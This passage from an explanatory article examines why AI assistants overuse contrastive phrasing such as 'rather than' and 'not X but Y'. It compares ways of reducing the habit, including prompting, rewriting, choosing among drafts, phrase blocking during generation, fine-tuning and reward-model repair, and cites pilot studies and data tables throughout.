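The amplification formula shows how much such a loop could matter for contrasts. In the earlier example, one round of training raised a phrase from 5% of answers to 31%. If the next model started at 31% and went through the same training, it would use the phrase in 80% of answers, even though the raters' preference had not changed. This is only an illustration, since real developers mix in other data and can filter out habits they notice.

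Developers have disclosed much less about contrasts. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour at OpenAI, called the form "contrastive phrasing" in an email to Oremus. Romaniuk acknowledged that ChatGPT uses it too often and wrote that the company was working to broaden the model's repertoire, but this doesn't establish what causes the overuse. Anthropic and Google didn't respond to interview requests. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, told Oremus it was plausible that human reviewers had given the form high marks because it suggests nuance and insight.

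Preference tuning on commercial data remains the best-supported explanation for the overuse of contrasts. Raters and reward models show a small preference for some of these forms, and the formula can turn a small preference into a large habit. Liang's experiment shows that training for satisfaction can make text emptier, but nobody has shown all of these effects in one model. The preference data may include rewards for honesty, and checkable rewards may add to the habit in models that reason at length. Promotional text and word-by-word generation probably help make the form available, but neither explains the differences between models.

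Outsiders can't settle this for the commercial models because developers keep the preference pairs, reward models and intermediate checkpoints private. A developer could repeat the goblin audit by searching its own training runs for "rather than" and checking which reward signals give higher scores to answers that contain it. Because many contrasts are useful, whereas most goblins were out of place, the developer would also have to separate the useful contrasts from the empty ones before comparing their rewards.

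## Reducing the forms without losing content

A developer can reduce a habit without knowing which stage of training caused it, and users can reduce it a fair amount through prompting alone. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Method | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | A few extra words per request | First, for anyone who uses an assistant |
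| Rewriting pass | One more model call per answer | When someone can check the rewrite against the draft |
| Choosing among several drafts | Several times the usual generation | When drafts vary and a program can also score their content |
| Blocking phrases during generation | Slower output | For an open model and phrases that are hardly ever useful |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and a training run | For many requests in one genre |
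| Repairing the reward model | New preference pairs, then retraining the assistant | For developers who train their own assistant |

Most of the evidence on contrasts comes from small pilot studies in Italian by Boggia, who measured how often contrasts occurred but not whether the text kept its content.

### Instructions

For the first pilot, Boggia generated 72 Italian texts with three sizes of Claude. Half of the prompts included an extra instruction to write affirmatively and avoid phrasing such as "Non è X. È Y" ("It is not X. It is Y"). The table gives contrasts per 10,000 words.

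| Genre | Without the line | With the line | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

Each rate comes from only 12 texts, and the drop in promotional writing could easily be chance. Boggia notes that the instruction brought the averages near the human rates of about 14 in oratory and 12 in argument. Those averages combine zeros from the two larger models with the rate of the smallest, which only halved. If the texts were of similar length, an average of 10.9 in oratory means the smallest model's rate was about 33, so none of the three was close to the human rate.

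Naming the unwanted wording in an instruction can make a model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined requests such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, and in 13% of the cases where the model avoided it.

*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that drafts contract bids. A note telling the model to avoid a term named that term five times. In response, the model wrote false contrasts such as "without requiring an X-hosted environment", which raised a question the client had never asked.

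Rewording the ban never helped, but a prompt that changed the task worked immediately. It told the model to write its first sentence, delete everything that came from the client's requirement, and start again if nothing specific remained. A parish council could adapt this for its library question: "Delete whatever we told you in the question. If nothing is left, write a different sentence." The final prompt named two remaining faults and gave a worked example of each, although the researchers concluded that naming a construction makes the model use it more. A developer who names a form in a prompt should therefore check that it hasn't become more common.

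Banning particular words may also fail to remove the style they belong to. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character in its replies than in private notes that the ban didn't cover. Yet 18.2% of the messages it sent unprompted contained words about sound, compared with 3.5% of people's messages. The companion's messages were about twice as long as people's, which explains only part of that gap. The study covers one open model, but its results are a reason to check for the style as well as the listed words.

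### Rewriting and choosing among drafts

Boggia also tried generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest contrasts, and asking a model to rewrite a single draft affirmatively. These are the rates per 10,000 words:

| Genre | Ordinary draft | Best of six | Rewritten draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Promotional | 82.1 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| Argument | 75.0 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
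| Overall | 59.9 | 20.9 | 0.0 |

Each genre had only two prompts. The starting rate for promotional text was 32.3 in the first pilot and 82.1 here, so comparing percentages across the two pilots wouldn't show which method is best.

Selection works only if the model writes at least one draft without the form. If a share p of drafts contains a contrast, and the drafts are independent, the chance that all six contain one is p⁶. That is under 2% when half of the drafts contain a contrast, but 53% when nine in ten do. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" in every research paper it wrote for Zamaraeva's team, so choosing among whole papers would never have produced one without the phrase. Choosing among drafts of each paragraph would work better.

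Picking the draft with the fewest contrasts also favors drafts that leave things out. A leaflet on ulcers can avoid the contrast "not from stress" by never mentioning stress, although many patients need that correction. It is safer to discard drafts that lack necessary facts first, and then count contrasts in the rest.

Rewriting takes less compute than generating six drafts and removed more contrasts, but a rewriter told to use affirmative statements may also delete useful corrections. An editor can reduce this risk by listing the draft's claims first and checking that each one is still in the rewrite.

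### Displacement

Revision can lower the rate of one form while raising that of another. In the experiment by Zamaraeva and colleagues, GPT-6-sol wrote research papers and then revised them after a critical review. The table gives raw matches per 1,000 words.

| Titles and abstracts | Version | "rather than" | "X, not Y" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First draft | 1.98 | 1.23 | 3.21 |
| 2019 | Revised | 1.84 | 1.77 | 3.61 |
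| 2026 | First draft | 2.24 | 1.42 | 3.66 |
| 2026 | Revised | 1.89 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

For the 2019 titles, "rather than" fell by 7% while the two forms together rose by 12%, so counting only "rather than" would suggest an improvement. The researchers argue that suppressing one phrase would probably lead the model to use another, because several forms can do the same job. This experiment supports their argument only indirectly, since the review criticised the papers' methods and nobody asked the model to use fewer contrasts.

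The three Claude models rarely replaced "rather than" with another contrast in the same sentence. The team matched sentences between drafts and revisions for these models, but not for GPT-6-sol. The Claude models removed "rather than" from 158 sentences and put another contrast in its place in only 29. Two of the three still used "X, not Y" more often after revising, mostly in new sentences. An editor who checks only the sentences that used to contain "rather than" would therefore miss most of the increase.

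Authors seldom cut the phrase either. Zamaraeva's team compared the first and latest versions of 793 preprints, many of which may have been written with a model's help. The rate of "rather than" rose from 0.92 to 0.99 per 1,000 words. In a slightly larger set, revisions added the phrase to 1,156 passages and removed it from 576. Only 86 of those removals left the words before "rather than" intact, which is the clearest sign that the author found the contrast unnecessary.

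Displacement could also have affected Boggia's pilots. The Italian detector counted only four templates built on "non", so if the models switched to *piuttosto che* ("rather than"), it would have recorded the switch as a success.

### Blocking phrases during generation

A program can also stop a phrase as the model writes it. The crudest way is to ban a token, but if "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", banning that token also blocks every other word that begins with it. Antislop, the system by Paech and colleagues, waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

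1. The model writes normally while a program searches the text for banned patterns.
2. When one appears, the program goes back to the pattern's first token and lowers its probability.
3. The model chooses again from the plausible tokens and continues from there.

The new probability is

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The program considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the leading one, so "mural" is excluded and the model writes "tapestry" after all.

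Antislop's list of overused patterns comes from comparing a model's fiction with human text, and includes clichés such as "voice trembling slightly". The comparison would probably miss "not X but Y", because the program drops common function words before counting two- and three-word sequences. Antislop uses regular expressions for contrasts instead, which reduced the rate of contrasts in text by Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to zero.

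A partial ban works better for words than for contrasts. It allows a banned word when the model has no other likely word, as with the tapestries. But a sentence can nearly always continue without a contrast, so the program may well block the informative "not from stress" in the ulcer leaflet as readily as it blocks an empty contrast.

Going back and trying again also slowed output, by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The researchers describe these as worst cases, and a handful of patterns should slow it less unless the model uses them constantly.

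### Fine-tuning

Paech and colleagues avoid the delay by training the model to follow the ban. Each time the program goes back, it saves the text so far, the rejected token and several alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya".

Their training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), raises the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected token until each leads by a set margin. The weight on each alternative is

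weight = (margin − current lead) / margin

limited to between 0 and 1. With a margin of 2, an alternative that leads by 0.5 has a weight of 0.75, and one that leads by 2 has a weight of zero, so training stops pushing it. Two penalties limit the side effects, a loose one on the tokens in the comparison and a strict one on the rest of the vocabulary.

The table compares FTPO with ordinary DPO on Gemma 3 12B, for lists of 2,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Vocabulary variety is relative to the original model.

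| Version | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary variety | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

FTPO removed more of the patterns and did much less damage. However, all of the writing was fiction, and language models graded it. The researchers tested the regular expressions that match contrasts only during generation, so these results don't show that FTPO can remove contrasts.

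The removal rate is a poor measure of success. When the researchers switched off the rule that stops training at the margin, removal rose from about 85% to 98%, but writing quality fell to 19.6.

Boggia fine-tuned a model to use fewer contrasts, using pairs of an emphatic sentence and a plain paraphrase. After DPO on 570 pairs, the model ranked the training pairs correctly, but its rate of contrasts on new prompts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on the plain halves of 797 pairs lowered the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. The second attempt also used more data and a larger adapter, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

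An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers add to a model without changing the original ones. Multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 adjusts the strength of the effect:

| Adapter strength | Oratory | Promotional | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

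Argumentative text reached the human rate of about 12 at a strength of 0.75. Oratory would reach its human rate of about 14 near 0.4, between two of the settings tested. Promotional text got worse before it improved, although each figure comes from only 12 texts. A company that produces one kind of document could measure which setting suits it, but a general assistant would have to identify the genre first.

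The human target rates are doubtful because Boggia's Italian detector was much less precise on human text (17%) than on model text (82%). If the same held here, only about 2 of the 12 contrasts detected per 10,000 words of human argument would be genuine, compared with about 10 of the model's 12.3. The adapter setting that seems to match the human rate would then leave about five times as many genuine contrasts as human text has, and full strength, which Boggia considers an overcorrection, might be closer to the human rate.

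### Repairing the reward model

If the reward model scores a form highly, retraining the assistant with the same rewards may bring the form back. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, such as vagueness, and used GPT-4o to add the fault to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models to score the original chosen answer above this worse version.

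On average, the share of pairs in which reward models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

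In these pairs, the chosen answer was already better before GPT-4o made the other one worse, so the reward model can often get the pair right without learning anything about the fault. To repair a preference for contrasts, a developer could pair two versions of the same answer, with and without the contrast, and prefer the plain one when the contrast is empty. The data should also include prompts in which the user holds a mistaken belief, with the version that corrects it preferred. Otherwise, the reward model may learn to penalise every contrast.

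Bharadwaj's team didn't train an assistant on the repaired rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why that step matters. The team tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models, and the average correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. They then used best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers to the same question.

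Correcting the reward models lowered win rates on a set of general questions in two cases and raised them in two, and it lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 3.6 points in one. After correction, four of the five models favored shorter answers to the same general question, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias for or against length. The correlation between length and score across all questions can hide this bias. If harder questions get longer answers and higher scores, that can cancel out a bias toward short answers within each question. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same question, so the bias still affects which answer is selected.

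In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170 and multiple-choice scores didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither effect. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score low.

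They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the score includes the true quality of every answer. The same repaired reward model can help one assistant and harm another because the two start out writing differently. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported detail to rule this out. A penalty on contrasts could similarly push a model towards confident overstatement or vague overviews, so a developer should test the repaired reward model on answers the assistant writes after training with it.

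### Checking a fix

To compare an assistant before and after a fix, run both versions on the same few hundred prompts and measure four things:

- **The whole family of forms:** every contrast template together, then tricolons and hedged endings, each with its own precision check.
- **Content:** the bits that the true claims give a specified reader, both in total and per word.
- **Accuracy:** the share of correct answers to open-ended questions, since multiple-choice scores missed the damage in Lamparth's experiment.
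- **Reader ratings:** judgments from several people who don't know which version they are reading.

Some of the prompts should contain a mistaken belief, to test whether the assistant still corrects it. Here are invented results for two fixes:

| Measure | Original | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasts per 1,000 words | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Words per answer | 250 | 150 | 230 |
| Bits per answer | 30 | 21 | 30 |
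| Bits per word | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| Readers who prefer it to the original | – | 45% | 60% |

Fix A has the lowest rate of contrasts and the most bits per word, but it loses 30% of the information and some accuracy. Fix B removes fewer contrasts but keeps the content.

### Aiming for the human rate or for zero empty uses

Boggia's target, the human rate for each genre, leaves room for needed corrections. A developer can also measure a model's rate automatically, without judging thousands of sentences one by one. If a model falls far below the human rate for a genre, it has probably started to drop useful contrasts.

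However, there is no good reason to copy the empty contrasts that people write. The ideal number is zero, because readers lose nothing when an empty contrast is deleted. Peng and colleagues point out that research on overused expressions, including how to suppress them, has mostly concerned frequency. But a model could match the human frequency by deleting its useful contrasts and keeping the empty ones.

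Aiming for zero is difficult because someone has to identify the empty uses, and readers seldom agree on them. Suppose a program removes 90% of empty contrasts but also 20% of useful ones. If 10 of a model's 100 contrasts are empty, it removes 9 empty ones and 18 useful ones, which does more harm than good. If 53 are empty, close to the share of unneeded contrasts that Peng's team found in commercial models' Mandarin, it removes about 48 empty ones and 9 useful ones, which is quite helpful.

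For a whole model, the human rate is a more practical target than zero, provided that the developer corrects it for false matches. An editor of a single report can aim for zero because they know who will read it.
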